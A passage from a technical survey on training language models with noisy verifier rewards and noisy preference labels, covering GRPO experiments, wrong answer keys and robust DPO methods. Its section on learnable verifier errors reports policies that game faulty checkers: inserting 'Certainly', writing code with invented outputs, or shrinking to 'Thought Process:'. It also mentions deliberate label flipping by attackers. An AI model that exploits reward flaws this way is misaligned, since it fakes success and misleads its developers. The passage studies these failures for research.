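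At J = 0.3, the model did better with false negatives only than with false positives only. This doesn't contradict the predicted slow finish under false negatives, because the models were still far from finishing. At p = 0.87, roughly the average at the start, J/σ is 1.55 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the expected gaps are in the same order but closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, because most groups with false negatives only get no reward. False positives do more damage on hard problems because the model gives many wrong answers that can be rewarded.

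### Flipping whole groups or single responses

Some models can learn despite a lot of fresh noise. Gupta and Joshi report a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2). The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. At 50%, where J is zero, the model did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning at worst.

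Reversing the rewards of all responses to a question is a mild kind of noise, because it changes the sign of every advantage in the group but not its size. If it happens 10% of the time, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% of its clean value. Flipping the rewards of single responses also raises σ, the standard deviation of rewards within the group, by which advantages are divided. When one response in eight is right and the group is large, flipping 10% of single rewards reduces the gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers to 66% of its clean value.

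Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of flip. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed. They redrew the noise each time a problem came up. With whole-group flips at rates of up to 20%, the average score at two late checkpoints was within one point of the clean score of 89.0. At 30%, it was 2.0 points below the clean score. At 40%, the best score of each run was on average 8 points below the clean runs. These estimates are rough because there were only a few runs per setting and 90 validation problems. The confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points.

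At a 10% rate, flips shared by the whole group lowered the best score by less than one point, while flips of single responses or single test results lowered it by 3.6 to 4.6 points. The pattern was similar for GLM4 9B, a model from another family, although most of these comparisons are based on one or two runs.

Another test by Plesner and colleagues can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm, because it applied each kind of error to the whole group. The two kinds were drawn independently. When only one occurs, every response in the group gets the same reward, so the group provides no signal about correctness. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged.

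### Correcting after normalisation

In GRPO, a learner that knows the error rates gains nothing by replacing the observed rewards with the surrogate rewards described earlier. The surrogate is a shifted and rescaled copy of the observed reward, and normalisation cancels any shift and any positive scaling. The correction must therefore act on the advantages after normalisation.

Gupta and Joshi describe two methods from 2025 that use estimated error rates to correct for noisy rewards. Mansouri and colleagues' noise-corrected GRPO, which estimates the error rates from labelled examples, gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics when reward models supplied the rewards. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction needs both error rates and becomes unstable as J shrinks, while the forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. To estimate that rate during training,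 a small language model rechecks about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. When the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

If the error rates are the same for every response, noise mainly shrinks the expected update, and a correction mainly enlarges it again. Egashira and colleagues describe the method of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. Such a change can make up for lost speed, but it can't create a learning signal where J is zero.

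How much noise lowers scores without correction depends heavily on the training setup. In the experiments of Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. They trained for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty, and either choice can turn slower learning into a lower final score. They also left out clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring it raised the noisy baseline's score by about 6 points. Noise can also damage other abilities. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on noisy mathematics rewards without correction, its score on ARC-C, a science question test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

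### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied persistent error in a fully controlled task, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers (for example, 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With a correct checker, training accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then built specific mistakes into the checker. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each trained model solved on the first attempt.

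| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

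**False negatives.** Persistent false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. Even a checker that rejected every response in English caused only a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. But if a checker rejects every answer on some subject, the model can't find a way around the error, because it gets no useful signal there.

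Random errors didn't always just delay learning either. OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run when the checker randomly rejected half of the model's correct answers. Longer training might have closed the gap, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

Persistent false positives did far more harm. When the checker accepted nearly correct sums, almost every response earned a reward by about step 50. All the advantages in a group were then zero, and accuracy stopped rising, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. When the checker rewarded "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and mostly did the arithmetic correctly, so accuracy also reached a plateau. When it rewarded "python", they learned to write code followed by an invented output, and accuracy collapsed.

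To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger as the average advantage, under the true reward, of the responses that contain it. The value is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. They then ran about 60 more experiments on OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these show the main pattern.

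| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | Uses the phrase in correct working |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in correct working |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt and gives no answer |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solves the sums without the phrase |

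A trigger that correlates with good answers spreads along with them, even if it is rare at first, and causes a plateau. One that correlates with bad answers causes a collapse if it is common at the start, but usually disappears if it is rare. A trigger the policy never produces has no effect. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and its learning curve resembled the clean one.

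The initial error rate therefore predicts the damage poorly. In one test, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, but the models did worse, especially OLMo, apparently because the checker now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. By contrast, a checker that accepted any response within a certain range of lengths mostly just delayed learning, because the models had trouble producing responses of those lengths.

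A trigger also does less harm if it works only some of the time. When "python" earned a reward in 80% of cases instead of always, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger and learned almost normally.

J helps to explain this. If the trigger is always rewarded, J is zero among the responses that contain it, because right and wrong answers earn the same. If the trigger is rewarded at random half the time, wrong answers with it earn 0.5 on average and right ones earn 1, so J is 0.5 and the model again has a reason to be correct. Once the model gets more than half the sums right, solving them also earns more reward on average than writing "python" and inventing an answer.

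Occasional access to a correct checker helped in a similar way. With one used at every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Egashira and colleagues had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working.

### Wrong answer keys

A checker can work perfectly and still reward wrong answers if the answer key is wrong. Suppose that the key for one question is wrong and that a share f of the model's wrong answers match it. The checker then rejects every right answer (FNR = 1) and accepts a share f of the wrong ones (FPR = f), so for that question

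J = 1 − f − 1 = −f.

Even if J is positive on average over the dataset, it is zero or negative on every question with a wrong key.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this kind of error, starting with a dataset from earlier work in which every answer key was supposed to be wrong. The keys were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked as incorrect. But 8 of the first 20 keys they inspected were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had not recognised an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers, compared these with the keys using a program and a GPT-5 judge, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

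They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answer keys, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop across the benchmarks grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

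These wrong keys were easy to match because they came from the model itself. The model's average reward during training was about 2.5 times as high as with correct keys, and its responses became shorter and less varied. When it could try each problem several times, it solved fewer problems than before training.

Using random numbers as answer keys did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. This drop is surprising because an answer rarely matches a random number, so J is close to zero. One possible explanation is that GRPO amplifies the rare matches. If one response in a group of 16 earns a reward by accident, its advantage is 3.9.

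Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms on data with 50% wrong keys. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO on the same data, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. One was the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. The correction assumes the same rates for every question, so it can't be used to identify the questions with a negative J.

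Zhu and Kang also tested real errors, using BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries (Text2SQL). They checked 600 examples by hand and found errors in 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples. Training on the originals lowered accuracy on a corrected test set by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The forward correction did not consistently help either.

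### Labels that the policy can and cannot reproduce

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides wrong answer keys into inactive and active labels. An inactive label is a wrong answer that the policy never produces, so every response to the question earns zero and the policy learns nothing from the group (J = 0). An active label is one that the policy does produce, so training reinforces it (J < 0).

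Inactive labels can still lower a model's performance. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems after replacing some of the answer keys with strings that the model was unlikely to write. Its average score on six benchmarks was 44.5 with 10% of the keys replaced and 36.1 with 50% replaced.

Their remedy, online label refinement, relies on their observation that early in training, accuracy improves about as fast on wrongly labelled problems as on correctly labelled ones, because skills learned on one problem help with others. After an initial phase, the method therefore replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of responses is rising and the same answer has been the most common one over the course of training. With half the keys replaced by inactive labels, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9. Over noise levels from 10%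 to 90%, the average gain was 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones.

The method depends on the model being right more often than it repeats the wrong label. If the model makes the same mistake increasingly often, that mistake passes both tests and becomes the new key.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

The papers by Plesner and colleagues and by Zhu and Kang describe different errors, although their titles seem to contradict each other. In the main experiments of Plesner and colleagues, every problem had a positive J up to a flip rate of 50%, and the errors changed each time a problem came up. In Zhu and Kang's main experiments, the errors never changed, and J was zero or negative on every affected problem. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the papers in much the same way, by distinguishing random flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes.

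The amount of noise also differs. Zhu and Kang found the largest losses in mathematics when every answer key was wrong. With 10% wrong keys, the loss was 1.5 points, less than Plesner and colleagues found when they randomly flipped the rewards of 10% of individual responses. The tasks and models differ, so the losses aren't closely comparable, but a small share of wrong keys is not always worse than a similar share of random errors. Fixed errors are more dangerous mainly because more training doesn't average them out and can make them more frequent.

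Plesner and colleagues replaced unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's best true score was 87.1, against an average of 90.0 with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the true score peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the results the smaller one accepted were wrong. The experiment had only one run per judge and did not establish whether the policy had learned to exploit particular errors.

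### Differences between model families

The result also depends on the model's pretraining. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with wrong labels on up to 90% of prompts. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when many labels were wrong. Once half the labels were wrong, Llama models trained on mathematics did clearly worse on new problems, as did Qwen models trained on graph puzzles, which are rare in Qwen's pretraining data.

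Llama's reward during training hardly depended on how many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the labels. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two model families to pretraining rather than to anything inherent in them. To test this, they gave a Llama model more mathematical pretraining and then trained it on worked examples with explicit reasoning, after which it could learn from noisy rewards. The worked examples were essential, and the extra pretraining strengthened their effect.

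Strong prior knowledge may also explain why some models improve when trained on rewards that carry no information. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on problems from AIME 2025. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations. Clipping may favour responses that the model is already likely to give, including a useful habit of reasoning in code. The model may also have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Others argue that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that strong models outside the Qwen family gain too. The dispute is unresolved, but a higher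 score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the rewards were informative.

### What injected errors cannot show

Researchers who inject an error choose its trigger, so their experiments can show what happens once a policy finds it, but not how many triggers a real verifier has or how easily a policy will find them. In the studies of natural verifiers in Gupta and Joshi's survey, outcomes varied widely. One language model judge accepted responses that opened with a generic reasoning phrase, and 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty responses. But when a policy was trained on unit tests that let some wrong programs pass, its training reward was inflated by about 8 points while its accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The policy had not learned to produce more of the programs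 that the tests wrongly accepted.

An audit before training can miss such differences because it measures errors on a fixed set of responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, which requires a more reliable check on at least a sample of them. Even the "true" reward in these experiments is usually another program. Unit tests can miss bugs, and the supposedly wrong keys that turned out to be right had passed through an automatic checker.

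The studies also cover a narrow range of models. Of the 46 in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few use models with more than 32 billion parameters. Since Qwen and Llama can respond so differently to the same share of errors, a noise level that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

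## Experiments with noisy preference labels

Preference data has no known correct labels, so researchers who study wrong labels must choose which labels to treat as correct. Most label pairs of responses using a known reward function or a large reward model, then corrupt some of those labels. Others treat the labels in an existing dataset as correct and flip a share of them.

### Simulated teachers in robot control

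Simulated robots suit the first approach because the simulator's own reward can rank any two clips of behaviour. In 2021 Lee, Smith and colleagues used this in a benchmark called B-Pref, whose simulated teachers compare short clips and are irrational in different ways:

- The mistake teacher reverses correct labels at random, at a fixed rate.
- The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs most on close pairs.
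- The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of each clip.
- The equal teacher calls close pairs a tie.
- The skip teacher refuses to label a pair if both clips are poor.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) focused on the mistake teacher because flipping only 10% of the labels could sharply lower performance in B-Pref. Their method, RIME, extends PEBBLE, which alternates between training a reward model on labels and training a policy on that reward model.

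RIME adds a filter based on the loss. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so a label to which the reward model assigns a very low probability is suspect. RIME ignores labels whose loss exceeds a moving threshold and reverses those with a predicted probability below 0.1%. The threshold is looser early in training and when losses vary widely, because a changing policy keeps producing clips that differ from earlier ones.

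RIME also warm-starts the reward model, because an untrained one can't be used to separate correct labels from incorrect ones. In PEBBLE's initial exploration phase, the agent earns reward for reaching unusual states. RIME trains the reward model to predict this reward before any labels arrive. The table shows average results on two tasks at a flip rate of 30%.

| Method | Walker (return) | Button press (success rate) |
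|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 28% |
| PEBBLE with warm start only | 483 | 26% |
| PEBBLE with filter and reversal only | 457 | 65% |
| RIME | 741 | 80% |

Averaged over five label-flip rates of up to 30%, RIME clearly beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks and scored about the same on the sixth, Cheetah (602 against 605). On Walker, neither of RIME's two parts helped much without the other.

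These averages understate the effect of noise, because Cheng and colleagues gave every method at least twice as many labels once the flip rate reached 20%. With 500 labels on Walker, RIME's return was 909 at a 10% flip rate, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels at 30% raised it to 741, close to the 20% result but still below it. The same happened on the two other tasks where they tried this. These results are consistent with the theory of random flips, under which moving from 20% to 30% requires 2.25 times as many labels.

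Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to label clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 such labels and did much better than PEBBLE. If the errors had been random flips, 100 labels at that rate would have carried about as much information as four clean ones. Many of the disagreements were more likely about clips of similar quality, or about what makes a good backflip.

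### Errors that depend on the pair

People are more likely to mislabel a pair of clips when the clips look alike or when an important detail, such as a ball behind a goalpost, is hard to see. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated such errors. One kind was more likely the more similar the clips were, either in their raw measurements or in a neural network's compressed version of them. Another depended on how much the forces at the robot's joints differed. A third, margin noise, flipped the labels of the pairs whose clips received the closest scores from the current reward model. Hybrids combined margin noise with one of the others.

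RIME was tested on three robots with 10% to 40% of labels wrong. Random flips were compared with eight other kinds of error at the same rate, including one designed to evade RIME's filter. In 65 of the 96 comparisons, the other kind of error led to a lower average return than random flips. Each average covers only five runs, which often varied widely, but some differences are too large to dismiss. On Cheetah with 40% wrong labels, RIME's average return was 309 under random flips, 270 under errors on similar clips, 2 under margin noise, and almost exactly 0 under a hybrid of the last two. On Walker with 30% wrong labels, however, six of the eight kinds did less harm than random flips.

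RIME's filter flags labels to which the reward model assigns a low probability, which helps to explain the failures. When the model gives each clip in a pair a 50% chance of being better, both possible labels have the same loss, 0.69, so the filter cannot detect a wrong label by its loss. Margin noise puts all the errors on such pairs, and the set of pairs changes as the model learns. Wrong labels on clips that really are similar do less damage, because the clips' rewards are usually similar too.

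Methods without a denoising step sometimes performed best. On Cheetah with 40% hybrid errors, PEBBLE scored 280 and RUNE, a variant that explores where the reward model is uncertain, scored 240. SURF, which labels extra pairs with its own reward model, was often the worst of the four methods, probably because the extra labels multiplied the model's mistakes.

Li and colleagues report that RIME failed to come first in 94% of settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the Cheetah figure is worse than that. Cheetah is also the task where RIME had no advantage over PEBBLE in the original experiments. On Quadruped with 10% wrong labels, RIME had the highest average return under every kind of error for which the paper compares all four methods. The filter can make results much worse when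 errors fall where the reward model is unsure, but the results don't show that doing without it is generally better.

In another test, vision-language models from the Qwen2.5-VL series replaced the simulated teacher. The smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, mostly when the two images were nearly identical. The agent still learned, reaching a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. In a harder task, where a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, the three models mislabelled 30% to 46% of pairs and no agent succeeded. The larger models had only one run each.

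### How much noise language models tolerate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, made an early measurement of how a language model's performance changes with the amount of noise in its preference labels. They generated pairs of summaries and dialogue replies with T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, and treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct. They then corrupted these preferences at different rates, trained T5-Large on them with DPO, and measured how often the reward model preferred the trained model's responses to those of the starting model.

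At error rates below 30%, raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong, but at 50% it made the model slightly worse. Later papers sometimes cite the 30-point loss without mentioning that it applies only at error rates above 40%.

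Gao and colleagues found little difference between three kinds of noise: random flips, choices from a Bradley-Terry model with a raised temperature, and normally distributed errors in the reward scores. They counted a label as wrong if it contradicted the large reward model. But the raised-temperature labels contain no flips. They are exactly what honest annotators would produce if every true reward were smaller by a constant factor, so with enough data a learner would recover the correct ranking.

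A stronger KL penalty did not reduce the damage. More dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, made results worse. Removing close pairs helped with the second and third kinds of noise, even when it discarded more than half the data. It did not help with random flips, which are equally common on close and clear pairs.

The curve bends, whereas the signal that survives random flips, 1 − 2ε, falls in a straight line. The two are compatible because, as in the bound for robust DPO, the number of clean labels that would carry the same information falls with the square of 1 − 2ε:

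| Flip rate | Signal, 1 − 2ε | Equivalent share of clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 64% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 36% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 16% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4% |
| 45% | 0.1 | 1% |

If a sixth of the data would be enough to train the model well, a 30% flip rate does little harm. Performance drops only when the equivalent share of clean data becomes tiny. On this account, the flip rate at which performance starts to drop should move towards 50% as the dataset grows. The theory does not predict the win rate itself.

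More recently, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how flipped preference labels affect DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compared each trained model with one trained on unflipped labels. The win rate was 50.0% without flips, 45.9% at a flip rate of 10%, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. As Gao and colleagues also found, each ten-point increase in noise in this range lowered the win rate by less than ten points. The flip rates stop at 30%, so the experiment doesn't test the steep part of the curve.

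The evidence is weaker for the claim that the kind of noise hardly matters. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds, but none favours a particular feature, such as length, or concentrates errors on the clearest pairs. Li and colleagues' robot experiments show that different kinds of error can have very different effects at the same error rate.

### R3M: an offset for each label

Instead of filtering labels, a learner can include the possible error in its model of each label. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do this with a method called R3M. They add a separate offset δ to the Bradley-Terry model for every labelled pair:

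P(label) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ).

A large positive offset lets the model fit a wrong label without changing the rewards. Unpenalized offsets could fit every label, and the reward model would learn nothing, so the loss includes an ℓ1 penalty, λ|δ|. This type of penalty sets many values to exactly zero.

Training alternates between the offsets and the reward model. With the rewards fixed, the best offset has a simple formula:

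δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)), 0).

The offset is zero if the model gives the label a probability of at least 1 − λ. Otherwise it raises the probability to 1 − λ, so R3M caps the pair's weight in the next update at λ. With λ = 0.6, a label that the model gives a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.95. A lower cap gives more protection, but a cap below 0.5 also reduces the weight of some labels that the model gives a probability above 0.5.

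The theorem covers a finite set of prompts and responses with bounded rewards and offsets. If a share α of n labels has non-zero offsets, the squared error in the rewards is at most of the order of

κ² × (α + number of prompt-response combinations / n),

where κ is large when the logistic curve is flat somewhere in the allowed range. If there are no more wrong labels than rewards to estimate, the error shrinks as fast as with clean data. If the wrong share stays constant, an error of order κ√α remains, as in several of the worst-case guarantees.

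The theorem sets the penalty to 1/n on a loss averaged over n pairs. At that value, raising any offset adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss, so every offset stays at zero and R3M becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore bounds the damage that sparse errors can do to standard training, but it does not show that the offsets help.

Bukharin and colleagues compared R3M, with its penalty tuned, to standard training on three simulated robots. They tested stochastic, myopic and "irrational" errors, the last of which reverse the labels of the clearest pairs. R3M had the higher average return in 26 of 27 settings. The irrational errors did the most harm. On HalfCheetah, standard training earned 94% of the return possible with the true reward when 6% of labels were wrong, 84% at 12.5% and only 9% at 25%. R3M earned 90%, 87% and 21%. Capping a label's weight helps,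 but learning still largely fails when a quarter of the labels are wrong and those labels are the most informative ones.

They also applied R3M to DPO with Llama-2-7B, using human preference data without added label flips. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the responses, and R3M's win rate over the starting model was 64.1% on dialogue, compared with 59.9% for DPO, and 62.1% on summaries, compared with 57.7%. With 800 test prompts, chance could account for part of these gaps. R3M gave non-zero offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. These shares depend on the penalty, so they do not estimate how many labels are wrong. However, Claude agreed less often with the labels that had offsets.

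### A flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary with the content of the pair. If p is the probability of the label under the Bradley-Terry model, their method, FA-DPO, uses the loss

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)),

where a logistic regression predicts ε for each pair. Its inputs are the average and the difference of three quantities for the two responses: their length, their log-probability under the policy, and their implicit reward. After a warm-up with the language model, training alternates between the regression and the policy.

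The loss multiplies a pair's usual DPO weight by

(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε).

Suppose the model assigns a label a probability of 5% and the predicted flip rate is 20%. FA-DPO lowers the label's weight from 0.95 to 0.12, whereas Robust DPO would raise it to 1.28. If the predicted flip rate is 50%, FA-DPO ignores the pair, and above 50% it trains towards the opposite label.

Xu and colleagues prove that learning is consistent if the estimated flip rates are accurate, which is a demanding condition. The inputs used to estimate those rates also stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so the method can learn that people err more on long responses, but not that they wrongly favour the longer one.

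### A reliability weight for each label

Luo and colleagues give every label its own reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and model its probability as

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

A pair with weight w = 1 trains as in DPO, one with w = 1/2 has no effect, and one with w = 0 trains with its label reversed. A penalty on −log w keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a chosen cut-off, measured in units of the typical spread of margins. The penalty stops growing once w is small enough, so with suitable settings the weight on a strongly contradicted label can fall to 0.

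It is hard to tell whether a single label is wrong. Even when the true rewards are known, if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test misjudges it 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 5% of the time when they differ by 3. Luo and colleagues prove that their method can still recover the direction of the rewards, and the clearest flips, when a fixed share of labels is wrong. R3M's theorem requires that share to shrink for the error to vanish. The new proof assumes linear rewards, increasingly clear preferences and a starting model whose reward direction is already roughly correct, and it does not cover the settings they used for language models.

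In simulations with linear rewards and randomly flipped labels, reliability weighting had an average relative error of 0.381, compared with 0.632 for DPO. But using a likelihood with one flip rate for all labels gave an error of 0.385, so individual weights added very little in these simulations.

Luo and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used a separate reward model to compare each result with DPO trained for two epochs (passes through the data) on the original labels. They gave robust DPO and cDPO the true rate of added label flips. PLC-DPO, a 2026 method by Cho and colleagues, blends the losses for the given label, the reversed label and a tie. The table shows percentage win rates averaged over three runs.

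| Epochs | Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO | 37.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| 1 | Robust DPO | – | 34.1 | 30.1 | 26.8 |
| 1 | cDPO | – | 32.7 | 29.5 | 25.7 |
| 1 | PLC-DPO | 48.5 | 44.8 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| 1 | Reliability weights | 48.8 | 46.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| 2 | DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| 2 | Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| 2 | cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
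| 2 | PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| 2 | Reliability weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

After two epochs, reliability weighting with 30% of labels flipped beat DPO trained on clean labels. Finding the flipped labels probably doesn't explain this, since the method reduced the weight of only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the others. With these settings it could not reverse any label, because the weights never fell below about 0.54. PLC-DPO's win rates were just as high, although its corrections landed on flipped labels no more often than chance would predict. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added.

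Both may simply move the policy further in the same number of steps. Luo and colleagues note that reducing the weight of contradicted labels widens the policy's margins, and DPO was still improving rapidly between the first and second epochs. Accuracy on held-out preferences is also consistent with this explanation. With 30% flips, it was 61.2% for reliability weighting, 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for cDPO, the reverse of their order by win rate. Comparing the methods at an equal KL divergence from the starting model would help to test the explanation.

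### Soft labels

When several people label the same pair, the share of votes for each response can replace the single label. If 70% choose response A, a soft label of 0.7 trains the model towards a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The loss is the same weighted sum that cDPO uses, but the weights come from the votes on each pair instead of one assumed error rate. Soft labels preserve the strength of a preference, which a majority vote exaggerates. They don't remove random flips or a bias that the annotators share.

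The equal teacher in B-Pref gives a simple kind of soft label, marking close pairs as 0.5. Cheng and colleagues found that PEBBLE's average return with this teacher was 931 on Walker and 743 on Quadruped, compared with 877 and 620 when every label was correct and ties were not allowed. The runs varied too much to establish that allowing ties improved returns, but there was no sign that it reduced them.

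### What the results depend on

The number of training epochs can change the conclusion. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, robust DPO was no better than DPO after one epoch but led by 3.5 to 5.5 points after two. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered the win rate of reliability weighting by 17 points after one epoch, but did not lower it at all after two. Methods that judge labels by the model's own predictions need a model that has trained long enough for its predictions to reveal wrong labels, but not so long that it has memorised them. Two epochs may be too many or too few for other datasets.

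Many of the results also rely on information that a developer with noisy data would not have. Luo and colleagues tuned every method in their simulations on clean validation labels. When they fixed the cut-off at 0.85, the value they used for the language model, the average error of reliability weighting under random flips rose from 0.381 to 0.502. Reliability weighting then did worse than plain DPO at a flip rate of 10%. Gao and colleagues used the true reward model to decide which pairs to remove. Li and colleagues improved on RIME by discarding suspect pairs, but they gave the algorithm the kind of error in advance. RIME itself relied less on such information, since Cheng and colleagues kept most of its settings the same across tasks.

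**Existing errors.** Added flips come on top of any errors already in the data. If a share ε₀ of the original labels is wrong at random and researchers flip a further share ε₁, the surviving signal is

(1 − 2ε₀)(1 − 2ε₁).

If 25% of the original labels are wrong, randomly flipping 20% of all labels raises the total error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% raises it to 45%. Results plotted at "0%" noise may therefore already reflect many wrong labels. Robust DPO will also correct too little if it is given only the added noise rate. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by using a large reward model to supply the original labels, but their results then measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

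### What simulated flips leave out

Randomly flipping preference labels weakens the evidence for the true preference without favouring any other. Real annotators may consistently prefer longer, more confident or more flattering answers, in which case collecting more labels strengthens the evidence for the wrong reward. An attacker who flips labels deliberately can also push the learned reward in a chosen direction.

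Luo and colleagues simulated a bias of this kind by concentrating flips on pairs with high values of an irrelevant feature. When the features had a skewed distribution, DPO's estimate of the reward's direction was off by 0.59 radians on average, compared with 0.38 under random flips, though the simulations also differed in how the features were distributed. At a flip rate of 40%, every method was off by more than one radian, or about 58 degrees.

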